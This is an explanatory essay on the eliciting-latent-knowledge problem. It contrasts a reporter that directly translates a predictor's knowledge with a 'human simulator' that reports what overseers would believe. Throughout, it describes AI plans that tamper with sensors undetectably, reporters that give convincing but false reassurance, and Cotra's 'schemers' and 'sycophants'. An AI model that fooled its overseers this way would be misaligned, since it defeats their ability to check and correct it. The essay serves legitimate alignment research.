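# The human simulator in the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem

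## The task: getting a model to report what people cannot see

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The problem is how to train an AI system to report facts it relies on when the people questioning it cannot check those facts themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. The main obstacle they describe is the human simulator, a system that answers each question with what a human overseer would believe. Its answers are therefore reliable only while the overseer can tell what is going on.

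*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, the AI developer Anthropic still listed the problem among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a story to explain the problem. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so the AI chooses the actions. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A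 search procedure then looks for the action sequence whose forecast footage the second model rates highest.

People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and for those the raters must rely on the footage alone. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that lets the thief leave a convincing fake on the pedestal produce the same footage and earn the same rating. In the version in Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The search selects plans only by how highly people rate the footage, so the taped photo meets its criterion and the thief has not outwitted the AI.

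More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to them, but they decline to rely on them for two reasons. First, extra sensors may stop working once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough. Even a guard who visits the vault in person is a kind of sensor, and a capable system could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report. Second, they think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Another option is to avoid such AI altogether, but if it works very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build it.

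Their own route starts from the observation that the predictor already contains the missing information. To make this precise they use a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. In a small example, "rain" and "sprinkler" both point to "wet grass", and seeing wet grass raises the probability of each. The SmartVault's predictor, in their model, fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the actions, works out probabilities for everything else, and reads off the later footage. Write *b* for the footage before, *a* for the actions, *v* for the footage after, and *z* for a full state of affairs, on camera and off. The forecast is then

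P(*v* | *b*, *a*) = Σ P(*v* | *z*) × P(*z* | *b*, *a*), summed over all *z*.

Suppose a plan leads with probability 0.9 to a world where the thief has the diamond and a photo covers the camera lens, and with probability 0.1 to a world where the diamond sits safely in view. The camera shows a diamond in both worlds, so the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen with certainty, and the rater sees only that forecast. The 0.9 is inside the predictor, in the term P(*z* | *b*, *a*), and without it the predictor could not account for a diamond on screen after a robbery. Facts like this, which the model uses but the people questioning it cannot observe, are its latent knowledge.

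*Is ELK enough?*, a post based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, points out a gap in the argument. A plan might permanently feed every sensor the data it would have received had the AI done nothing. The real diamond would then have no effect on the footage, so a predictor that saves computation could stop tracking it and reuse its "diamond" variable for the fake one. Even a perfectly faithful translation of that predictor's state would yield "yes, the diamond is in the vault". A question about tampering would still get the right answer, because the predictor must track whether the sensors still reflect the room to know when the shortcut is safe. In a harder case from the post, the plan builds a second, smarter AI and the predictor can foresee only that the footage will look normal, so even the question about tampering might fail. Commenters replied that the problem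 depends on keeping the component that makes plans separate from the one that answers questions, and the post's author agreed that the examples would not apply if the two shared their computation. The gap matters little for the basic story, because a vault owner who learns that the footage is fake has enough reason to reject the plan.

Christiano and colleagues try to elicit the predictor's latent knowledge by attaching a reporter, a second output "head" that shares the predictor's computation about what is happening and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner can discard the plan without understanding how the theft works.

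### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The reporter has to be trained, and explaining why that is hard takes a few terms from machine learning. Training changes the numbers inside a neural network, in many small steps, to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a reporter, the loss is roughly the number of answers that people marked wrong, so three bad answers in a hundred examples make a loss of three. The examples come from a range of cases called the training distribution. For the SmartVault, this might be footage of clumsy burglaries that people can follow from beginning to end.

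Generalization is what a trained system does with cases that were not in its training data. Alexander imagines a robot that is rewarded for putting strawberries in a metal bucket but learns to throw red things at shiny ones. Away from the strawberry field, it rips off somebody's red nose and throws it at a streetlight. Inductive bias is a training method's tendency to arrive at one solution when several fit the examples equally well. Alexander's example is an AI that is penalized for killing people in training data where nobody has purple hair. "Kill nobody" and "kill nobody without purple hair" fit the data equally well, but training would probably produce the first because it is simpler.

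People can grade the reporter's answers only when they know what happened, so the training data leaves out the cases they need a reporter for. A direct translator, which puts the predictor's understanding into human terms, can reach the same loss as a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe. When the losses are equal, inductive bias alone determines which one training produces.

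### The problem statement

Christiano and colleagues state the task for any system trained by gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a loss step by step. They begin with an "unaligned benchmark", which consists of a model design, a loss, and a procedure that finds settings with a low loss. A solution modifies the design so that the model takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs, but can afterwards answer a question in natural language. It also modifies the training procedure, which must use a similar amount of computation to the original. The resulting model must run in about the same time as the benchmark and do its original job about as well when it isn't asked a question. It must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer.

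The limits on cost and performance matter as much as the requirement of honesty. If an honest SmartVault cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary one, people would keep building the ordinary one, and the method would rarely be used.

The AI has to answer honestly only when people already understand the question and the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, it is clear that the original is gone. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it is unclear whether it is still the same diamond, and a method may answer either way. An ordinary question can be clear even if the AI's own concepts are utterly foreign to people. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields, but it should still answer yes to "Is this the chair I sat on a minute ago?" if nothing unusual happened. If someone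 has secretly substituted a lookalike, "nothing has happened to it" is plainly false.

The reporter also need not explain what its questioner cannot understand. If people would attribute an event to chance, the reporter can answer "chance" even if some exotic mechanism caused it. Christiano and colleagues think this modest kind of honesty could be enough for safety, since people who can verify that they are alive, healthy and unharmed can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. But they acknowledge that plain factual questions would not reveal an advertisement chosen to shift somebody's values over five years, and they look for a separate remedy for such manipulation.

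### When did the model know better?

The problem statement depends on the word "knows", and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that it has no formal definition of the word. To show that a method fails, a critic has to argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. The last point is easiest to establish when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

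An appendix breaks this down into seven signs. To illustrate them, suppose a thief has emptied the pedestal and covered the camera lens with a photo, and the reporter answers "no" when asked "Has anyone tampered with the camera?"

- The question is plainly about something in the world, here and in every relevant training example.
- The two possible answers are far apart.
- Tampering has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
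- The AI understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly in cases where people could tell (if that lowered its loss).
- Tampering matters to the AI's original job: the best forecast depends on whether it occurred.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably goes along with tampering, and this is part of why the forecasts are good.
- In this particular case, the same feature makes the forecast score much better than it would if the camera were working, since a working camera would show an empty pedestal.

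Christiano and colleagues offer these as strong evidence of knowledge when they all hold. They do not claim that knowledge requires them, and they do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary system. They rely on human judgment to settle disputed cases, and they do not expect a formal definition before somebody solves the problem. They go ahead because every method they had examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew. They argue that the field will have made a lot of progress by the time the failures become debatable.

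That answer is fair for someone trying to show that a method fails, since one blatant failure is enough. It works less well for certifying a method as sound, which also requires a view on the unclear cases. The difficulty remains. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs about the world, and whether current language models have beliefs is disputed.

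### Builder and breaker

The working method is a game between a builder and a breaker, though one researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the human might reason, and the builder says what a good reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible or inconsistent, but if that fails, the builder needs a new training method. In the first round, the builder suggests training on questions that people can answer confidently. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables, and offers the human simulator as the bad reporter.

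Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network reasons by tidy inference in a Bayes net. They reply that a predictor could work this way at least in part, that a sound method should be able to handle one that did, and that a messier predictor would be unlikely to make honesty easier to train. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, the organization also considered other test cases, such as deduction from premises that a neural network generates.

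The breaker's story must be plausible. A reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", does not count, because ordinary training methods would avoid it. A story can also turn out to be impossible. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes one in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. This is impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. He fixed the story by giving the AI a coarser but still unfamiliar model, and the objection to the training method still held.

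### The worst-case standard

A single plausible counterexample is enough to rule out a method in this game. Abram Demski explains in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) that any counterexample is allowed, however improbable.

Christiano and colleagues defend the standard mainly by arguing that a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people may work until AI can, then fail with little warning and little time to find another. The standard also has a practical advantage, since one can test many ideas on paper, against toy cases, in the time a single experiment takes. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, compares this approach with cryptography. A cipher designer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message, without believing it, because a cipher that is secure under that assumption will also be secure under milder conditions.

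Shlegeris also gives the best reason to doubt the worst-case approach. Worst-case assumptions suit a contest with an opponent, such as a misaligned AI looking for holes in its oversight, but gradient descent does not search for the reporter that would do the most harm. The risk therefore depends on how common bad solutions are among those that training might find, not just on whether one exists. If half of them were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. In the vault example, a method counts as a failure as soon as the human simulator fits the training data, though in practice the method might produce the simulator often, seldom or never. A researcher who discards every method with a conceivable failure may throw out simple ones that would have worked, and end up with elaborate schemes against dangers that never occur. The two sides of the game could instead argue over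 how likely a failure is, but that would require evidence about real networks, which they cannot get from pen and paper.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in its contest call that the situations behind its counterexamples may or may not come up in practice. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. In *My research methodology*, he gave about the same odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter. Partly for that reason, he wanted theoretical and experimental work to proceed side by side.

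## Two reporters that give the same answers in training

The direct translator and the human simulator use different methods to turn the predictor's internal state into an answer in human terms. Christiano and colleagues spell out both methods for the case in which the predictor and the people who label the training data each have a Bayes net.

A person labeling an example sees the list of actions and the footage from before and after them. The person infers how likely each state of affairs is, on camera and off, and then answers using the variables relevant to the question. People think in terms of diamonds, thieves and doors. The predictor may have variables for such things, but it may also use variables as fine-grained as the voltage on a wire.

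### The direct translator

The direct translator computes each of the person's variables from the predictor's variables. For example, the person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with the possible values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a separate variable for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The translator searches these positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's variable to the value that covers that position. A position between the vault's walls becomes "inside the SmartVault", and a very distant one becomes "out of the country". The reporter then answers the question using the same variables the person would have used. It uses the camera image only if the question is about the camera.

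A single location variable is a simplification, since there isn't always exactly one diamond, but a Bayes net can also represent more complicated arrangements. It is harder to say what makes a translation correct. Christiano and colleagues suggest that both nets forecast well because each corresponds to reality in some way. They think direct translation should go from the predictor's variables to the world, and then from the world to the person's variables. They admit that they can't specify these correspondences precisely, or even say why they should exist. For their purposes, one case with an obvious translation is enough, and the coordinates are such a case.

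The honest answer is less obvious when the human concept is itself mistaken. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, the AI understands that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, since something real made them ill together and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If a terrorist instead uses the guest list to poison all ten, the overseers may well infer miasma again, but the AI should not agree. Christiano and colleagues would not count a failure here against a training method, because the overseers' idea of miasma is not detailed enough to determine what an honest answer would be.

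Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem of translation by assuming that the AI and the real environment have the same variables, and that every question is about one of them. An honest answer is then the value that is most probable under the AI's own model. This definition is clean, but it applies only when nobody has to work out which of the AI's variables represent a diamond.

### The human simulator

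The human simulator takes only three things from the predictor's state: the footage before, the actions, and the predicted footage after. From these, it infers the values of the person's variables as the person would after watching that footage, and reads the answer from those values.

This is also a way to translate the AI's picture of the world into a human one. In an earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano described it as using the AI's model to generate observations, such as a video, and then working out which states in the human's model could have produced them. He worried that this might be the simplest way to translate between the two models, even though it gives wrong answers whenever the observations are misleading.

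Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator fills in the person's variables with what the person *should* believe, while the human simulator fills them in with what the person *would* believe on seeing that footage and those actions. "Should" here means according to the predictor. If the predictor is wrong about where the thief went, the direct translator will pass on the error, even though it has translated the predictor correctly.

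Both reporters can be written as compositions of functions, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next:

Direct translator: *D*(*q*, *z*) = *r*(*q*, *t*(*z*))

Human simulator: *S*(*q*, *z*) = *r*(*q*, *i*(*o*(*z*)))

The question is *q*, and *z*, as before, is a full state of affairs in the predictor's variables. The translation *t* turns *z* into a state of affairs in the person's variables. The function *o* keeps only what a person could observe, which is the footage and the actions. The person's inference *i* takes those observations and returns the state of affairs the person would conclude from them. The function *r* reads off the answer to *q*. The formulas assume that the person settles on one state of affairs, although someone unsure would spread probability over several.

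The two formulas differ only in how they get from *z* to the person's variables. The direct translator uses *t*, while the human simulator uses *o* and then *i*. The human simulator must therefore give the same answers about any two states of affairs that look the same to a person. For example, the earlier plan leads with probability 0.9 to a theft hidden behind a photo, and with probability 0.1 to a diamond sitting safely in view. The footage and the actions are identical in the two cases, so *i* receives the same input. If a person who watched the footage would be 99% sure that the diamond was there, the human simulator reports 99%. The direct translator applies *t* to each state separately and reports 10%.

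The human simulator can also be wrong when the relevant facts are visible to the person. The person sees the list of actions, which may include the step that disables the camera in a form they can't interpret. Somebody with the predictor's understanding could work out the theft from the same observations, but the human simulator can't, because *i* is the person's own way of drawing conclusions.

A follow-up question doesn't expose the problem either. When asked whether anyone has tampered with the camera, the human simulator runs the same inference on the same footage and answers "no", which is consistent with its first answer.

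People have disagreed about how to describe what is wrong with such a reporter. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano had called honest answering the "intended policy" and its rival the "instrumental policy", meaning one that answers well only because good answers keep the loss low. That description places the fault in the system's goal. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* places it in the system's structure instead. On this account, the human simulator is one example of a reporter that has learned to do its own reasoning when it should consult the predictor, and a reporter that learned its reasoning from human-level questions won't be able to handle harder ones. The formulas support the structural account. Once *o* has discarded everything off camera, the predictor's knowledge of a theft cannot reach the answer, whatever the system is trying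 to do. Replacing *i* with another way of guessing from the footage would not help unless it happened to be as good as the predictor in exactly the cases where people are fooled. The instrumental policy is a different worry, and in one way a wider one, because a system that answers only to score well will change its answers when the grading changes.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for preparing language models for better oversight than they get in training, extends the contrast between the two reporters to a single model with no separate predictor. The model's internal features track the truth, while its outputs suit whatever the evaluator can currently observe.

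### One thousand training cases and one hundred new plans

In Christiano and colleagues' more detailed training setup, a person picks a question that seems to have an unambiguous answer. The system samples a state *z* that fits the footage and the actions, the reporter answers from *z*, and the person assigns a loss, which is zero if the answer is good. The two reporters get the same loss when *t*(*z*) and *i*(*o*(*z*)) lead to the same answer. This happens whenever the person understands the situation and the predictor models it correctly.

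A made-up example shows how much two reporters can differ after giving the same answers in training. Suppose the question is always "Is the diamond in the vault?" A weak AI chose the plans in 1,000 training cases, and people judged all of them correctly. The diamond stayed in the vault in 700 cases. In the other 300, a thief took it in some obvious way, perhaps after throwing a cloth over the camera. A stronger AI then proposes 100 new plans. Ten of them contain tampering that no person could detect, and in all ten the diamond is gone. The predictor is right about every plan.

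| Cases | Number | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | Simulator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond kept | 700 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Training: obvious theft | 300 | No | No | No | 0 |
| New plans: diamond kept | 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| New plans: obvious theft | 20 | No | No | No | 0 |
| New plans: undetectable tampering | 10 | No | No | Yes | 10 |

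Both reporters finish training with a loss of zero. The training data included the cloth over the camera, so the human simulator has reported tampering correctly many times, and we can't use a good record on tampering to distinguish the two reporters. On the new plans, the human simulator is right 90 times out of 100, and all ten errors are on the plans with undetectable tampering.

An overseer can't find those errors by checking the answers against the footage, because the footage would match all 100 of the human simulator's answers and contradict ten of the direct translator's. Christiano and colleagues point out that people produced the training labels by watching videos, so the human simulator is in some sense the correct way to reproduce those labels. They add that it would do better than the direct translator if people ever made a mistake.

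In its contest call, the Alignment Research Center described two features of the hard case that rule out other ways of detecting the tampering. Once the tampering has happened, no further action may reveal it, for instance because a convincing simulation has replaced everything the camera and the actuators connect to. The plans that lead to undetectable tampering may also have nothing in common, as far as people can see, with the plans that lead to detectable tampering, in which case studying the detectable cases would not help people recognize the undetectable ones.

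### What a search does with the answers

Ten errors in 100 might be tolerable if the SmartVault picked plans at random, but it searches for the plan with the best score.

Suppose the search scores each plan by the probability the reporter gives that the diamond will be in the vault. Even a sound plan leaves some chance that a thief will get past it in full view of the camera, so say the best of the 70 sound plans scores 97%. The ten tampering plans control what the camera shows. A person watching would see a safe diamond every time, so the human simulator gives these plans 100%. The search takes the highest score, so it will always choose a plan that loses the diamond. With the direct translator as reporter, the same ten plans score zero, and the search chooses the sound plan that scores 97%.

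The result depends on the sound plans looking slightly worse. If they also scored 100%, the 80 top plans would tie, and a random pick among them would lose the diamond one time in eight. But sound plans will often look worse, because they have to deal with a real thief, while a plan that fakes the footage only has to produce a good picture.

Considering more plans also raises the risk of choosing one that fools people. Suppose only one candidate plan in 1,000 contains undetectable tampering, and that such plans always get the top score. A search of 100 random candidates has about a 10% chance of including at least one. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.9%. More computation would ordinarily make the vault safer by finding better defenses, but when the human simulator scores the plans, the extra computation mostly finds plans that fool people.

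The human simulator filters out some bad plans because it gives a low score to any theft that a person would notice. Only well-hidden thefts get through, so the filter selects for concealment. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar bad reporter and suggest that the SmartVault might tamper in one particular way because no other kind of tampering would get that reporter to answer that the diamond remains.

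A human simulator therefore leaves the vault's owner roughly where they were without a reporter. The original design selected plans whose footage looked good to people, while the new one selects plans that people would give reassuring answers about after watching the footage. Christiano and colleagues write that this would again be "incentivizing the SmartVault to tamper with sensors". The problem does not arise if the AI cannot tamper undetectably, or if no plan that does so is among the candidates. A human simulator could then be used for years without a serious error, until a more capable search found such a plan.

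### The Game of Life

The diamond story leaves many details vague, so Christiano and colleagues also work through a small artificial world in which they can define both reporters exactly. They use John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

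The predictor in this world has learned these rules and reasons about individual cells. The people don't know the rules and observe only the number of live cells in grids of 1,000 by 1,000. From changes in these counts, they have worked out a science of objects. It includes five kinds of object, labeled A to E, and two catch-all categories, "Active" and "Stable", for anything confusing. An A, for example, has size four and stays still, while a D has size five and moves diagonally. Their laws are rules of thumb, such as that an Active region gives off a D on 2% of steps. They can answer questions like "Where will the D that is at (4, 10) at time 30 be at time 34?" (at (5, 11)) without knowing that cells exist.

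Each of their objects is in fact a precise pattern of cells. A D, for instance, is the five-cell pattern called a glider. It is therefore clear what the direct translator should do.

Christiano and colleagues write out the predictor and both reporters in pseudocode. The predictor starts with a list of every history of the grid that obeys the rules, and a probability for each. It sets the probability to zero for any history that doesn't match the counts so far, then scales up the other probabilities so that they add to one. To make a forecast, it draws one of the remaining histories at random and reads off its counts.

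People reason in the same way, but about histories of objects. They start with a list of possible object histories, in which those that break the usual rules of thumb have low probability. They strike out any that don't fit the counts and scale up the rest. (The printed pseudocode starts from the predictor's list at this point, evidently by mistake.)

Every question takes the form "What's the probability that this location contains this object at this time?" The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that corresponds to the object. It then checks the histories that still have nonzero probability under the predictor and adds up the probabilities of those in which the pattern is at that location at that time. The total is its answer.

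The human simulator goes through the same histories but never looks for a pattern of cells. It extracts the counts from each history and passes them to the people's inference procedure, which returns a set of object histories with probabilities. For each object history that has the right object in the right place at the right time, the simulator multiplies the probability people would give that object history by the probability the predictor gives the cell history, and adds the product to the total.

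Written as sums, with *c* for a history of cells and *P*(*c*) for the probability the predictor gives it, the two answers are:

Direct translator: Σ *P*(*c*) × [1 if the pattern is there in *c*, otherwise 0]

Human simulator: Σ *P*(*c*) × [the probability people would give to the object after seeing the counts from *c*]

Both reporters use the predictor's probabilities, so the human simulator forecasts what people will observe at least as well as the direct translator does. It goes wrong only in the second factor, where it uses human opinion instead of checking the cells.

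Suppose the predictor considers three possibilities for some location. There is a real D with probability 0.6, an unfamiliar arrangement of cells that changes the counts exactly as a passing D would with probability 0.3, and nothing, with no effect on the counts, with probability 0.1. People who saw the counts would be certain of a D in the first two cases and certain there was none in the third. The direct translator answers 0.6, while the human simulator adds the first two probabilities and answers 0.9. If the unfamiliar arrangement never occurs in training, and the real D has the whole 0.9, both reporters answer 0.9, so nobody can tell them apart.

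The pseudocode defines what each reporter should answer, but it is not a practical method, because no computer could list every history of a grid this size. It also gives the direct translator a dictionary from objects to cell patterns, which training would have to discover in a real system. When the objects consist of very many cells, this dictionary may be longer than the people's whole science of objects, which would make the human simulator the simpler program.

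## What this made precise about pleasing evaluators

Long before anyone described a human simulator, people worried that AI systems would learn to satisfy their graders. Christiano and colleagues give much of the credit for the wider problem to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had studied it for years as "ontology identification", the search for a mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Several texts from before December 2021 come close to describing the human simulator, but they differ on what kind of failure it is.

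### Earlier versions of the worry

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The button presses, the "finger" of the title, are meant to point the AI to the concept of a strawberry, but they also fit other concepts, such as "thing from a strawberry farm", "thing that makes the second person think of a strawberry" and "anything that leads to a button press". An AI that learned one of the last two could put out a realistic plastic strawberry or build a small robot to press the button.

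The AI can't easily settle the matter by experiment. If it puts out a plastic strawberry, the second person presses the button, and the AI counts this as confirmation. The experiment only shows what causes button presses, so it always favors the concept closest to the button. Yudkowsky also expected the problem to appear late if the AI understood only strawberries during development and learned about the second person's psychology afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call this essentially the same counterexample as their own.

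Christiano had described his own version earlier, in an essay on information that people can't check. As *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* quotes it, the bad policy is to produce, on input *x*, the output *y* that minimizes the loss *L*(*x*, *y*). He called this the "instrumental policy" in later posts. In *A problem and three ideas*, a post on teaching models to answer honestly instead of predicting human answers, Christiano (2021) applied it to a model that watches video and answers questions about what happens next. An intended model that foresees somebody blackmailing Alice tomorrow would mention it when asked, while an instrumental one would predict what the people who produce the training data would say, and they may know nothing about the blackmail. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano asked whether a system that learns to answer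 honestly where people can check will also do so where they can't. He thought experiments on the systems of the day could reveal a lot.

Cotra, who later co-wrote the ELK report, explained the problem in terms of motives. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, September 2021) compares the people training a powerful AI to somebody hiring a person much more capable than they are. In the retelling in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a very rich eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a company and manage a fortune, with no résumés or references, only an interview or work trial that the child designs. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help, some are "schemers", who want the money and power for themselves, and some are "sycophants", who want to make the child happy in the short run, even when this does harm later. According to the summary of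 a later interview, *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, all three would produce the same output during training.

*Truthful AI* (October 2021) approaches the subject through standards of conduct. It defines honesty, lies and truthfulness for AI systems, and considers which institutions could govern them. It also proposes ways to judge whether a statement is a "negligent falsehood", roughly a false claim that an AI system should have been able to avoid.

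### A failure without a motive

The human simulator can be defined without a motive. Cotra's sycophant is described as wanting praise and the instrumental policy as aiming at a low loss, but the Game of Life pseudocode defines the human simulator completely without mentioning a goal. Christiano and colleagues also chose questions that avoid the issue of motive, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room. This is a question about the world, and people can discuss it without deciding whether the AI is "trying" to do something or "lying".

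The failure also doesn't require a labeling mistake. Yudkowsky argues that mistakes in the labels give the AI a reason to model the person at the button. In the ELK version, the human simulator and the direct translator fit the labels equally well even if every label is correct, which makes the problem harder to dismiss as sloppy data. More careful labeling can remove the advantage that mistakes give the human simulator, but it doesn't favor the direct translator.

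The idea that the failure appears only outside the training distribution was less new. Yudkowsky's late-developing AI and Cotra's three indistinguishable applicants both depend on it. But a motive doesn't determine when somebody will misbehave, since a sycophant might start on the first day after training or wait for a better opportunity. With two explicit functions, one can say exactly which states *z* lead to different answers.

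Christiano and colleagues describe their counterexamples as very simple obstructions to the kind of norms that *Truthful AI* proposes. A rule against deliberate deception does little to constrain a reporter that has no intentions. A rule against false statements covers the human simulator, but enforcing it requires someone to discover that a statement is false, which is hardest when the footage misleads everyone. The two projects also set different standards. A direct translator that repeats the predictor's mistake makes a false statement but still meets ELK's requirements.

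Because the human simulator is described without motives, it doesn't capture everything Cotra feared. Her sycophants take actions, so one that controlled the vault might itself tape the photo over the lens to earn praise. The human simulator only answers questions, and it becomes dangerous when a separate search uses those answers to choose plans.

### One question, four kinds of pleasing answer

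"Telling people what they want to hear" can mean predicting what an evaluator believes, maximizing their approval, repeating an opinion they have stated, or flattering them. These are easy to confuse because a single answer can do all four. The following made-up example shows how they differ.

A thief has taken the diamond and left a slightly blurred photo of it over the camera lens. The owner asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal? I bet somebody has stolen it." If she watched the footage, she would instead think the diamond was 80% likely to be there. The predictor's internal state encodes that the diamond is gone.

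| Behavior | How it produces an answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | Puts the predictor's picture into the owner's terms | "No." |
| Predicting belief | Works out what she would conclude from the footage | "Probably. About 80%." |
| Maximizing approval | Finds the answer she would rate highest | "Yes. You can see the light on its edges." |
| Echoing an opinion | Repeats the hunch in her question | "No, somebody has stolen it." |
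| Flattery | Pays her a compliment | "Few owners are as alert as you." |

The human simulator is defined only as predicting what a person would believe, so "what they want to hear" describes it poorly. When a theft is obvious, the human simulator will report it, however much the owner hates the news, because she would have concluded the same thing herself.

Cotra's sycophants maximize approval. This gives the same answer as predicting the owner's belief whenever she would rate her own answer highest. The two differ when she is unsure and a confident answer could win her over. Developers may already have a problem of this kind. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models that pursue apparent success on tasks that are hard to check, and identifies the way those tasks are graded in training as the likely main cause.

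The echo happens to be right in this example, while the human simulator is wrong. The definition excludes echoing because the human simulator's input is only the footage and the actions, not the owner's remark. A version that also read her remark could treat it as evidence of what she would conclude. If no footage could change her mind, predicting her belief and echoing her opinion would give the same answer.

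Flattery is even further away, because the compliment makes no claim about the diamond. A reporter could add it to any of the other answers, including the honest one.

Many tests of sycophancy in language models add an opinion to a question and check whether the answer moves toward it. The human simulator would pass such a test because it ignores the opinion. It would also pass a test for excessive compliments. A developer could train away both behaviors and still have a reporter that answers that the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks good.

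### From imitation to approval

The bad reporter described so far copies the answer a person would give. Training a model to imitate human answers naturally produces this kind of reporter, but it also penalizes an honest reporter for wording its answers differently. A commenter on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that predicting the wording a person would choose takes a fairly good understanding of how people think. An honest reporter that says "it's on the pedestal" when the person would have said "yes, still there" gets a worse score even though its answer is correct.

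Christiano and colleagues would therefore replace imitation with a less strict comparison. For each answer *A*, the procedure generates an alternative *A*′. The loss is 1 if a person judges *A* unambiguously worse than *A*′, and 0 otherwise. Wording no longer matters, and if the data is close enough to perfect, no alternative will be clearly better than the honest answer.

Few forecasts are unambiguously bad. If the diamond stayed in the room, we can't tell from that single case whether a reporter that gave this a 10% chance was clearly worse than one that gave it 90%. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing many possible states from the predictor and having the reporter answer about each one separately, so that each answer is either right or wrong. If a plan leads to a hidden theft with probability 0.9, an honest reporter would say "no, it's gone" in about 90 of 100 sampled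 states, and the share of these answers estimates the probability of theft.

The change of loss also changes the bad reporter. Write *g*(*q*, *o*(*z*), *a*) for how highly a person who has seen the observations *o*(*z*) would rate the answer *a* to the question *q*. The bad reporter under approval is then:

*C*(*q*, *z*) = the answer *a* for which *g*(*q*, *o*(*z*), *a*) is highest

Christiano and colleagues describe such a reporter as giving "the most convincing-to-a-human answers" on each input. It has the same blind spot as the human simulator because the ratings depend on *z* only through *o*(*z*).

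The convincing reporter is in one respect worse than the human simulator. In the example with the blurred photo, the human simulator reports the owner's 20% doubt, which might be enough for her to send a guard. The convincing reporter can talk her out of that doubt by pointing to the light on the diamond's edges. Approval is still the better choice for somebody trying to train an honest reporter, because it removes a penalty on honest answers. But it adds no penalty for the dishonest alternative, so at best the two score equally again.

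Changing the loss again would not remove the problem either. In the same post on optimism about generalization, Christiano argues that a policy could try to game any loss, and will then generalize badly wherever people can't tell a good answerer from a bad one. The earlier formula, "produce the *y* for which *L*(*x*, *y*) is smallest", already covers this because it doesn't specify *L*. It gives the human simulator if *L* measures the distance from a human answer, and the convincing reporter if *L* measures disapproval.

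### Where the reporter gets its model of people

To work out what a person would believe, a reporter needs a model of how people think. In Christiano's earlier framing, the AI already has one, because an AI that predicts the world well must also predict the people in it. *A problem and three ideas* uses illustrative numbers to show why training would favor reusing that model. Describing the world model takes *N* bits, where *N* is a trillion. Pointing to the part of it that predicts human answers takes another 1,000 bits. Translating the world model into natural language instead takes another 10,000, because the translation has to specify what the words refer to. A training method that favors shorter descriptions will select *N* + 1,000 over *N* + 10,000, which produces a reporter that predicts human answers.

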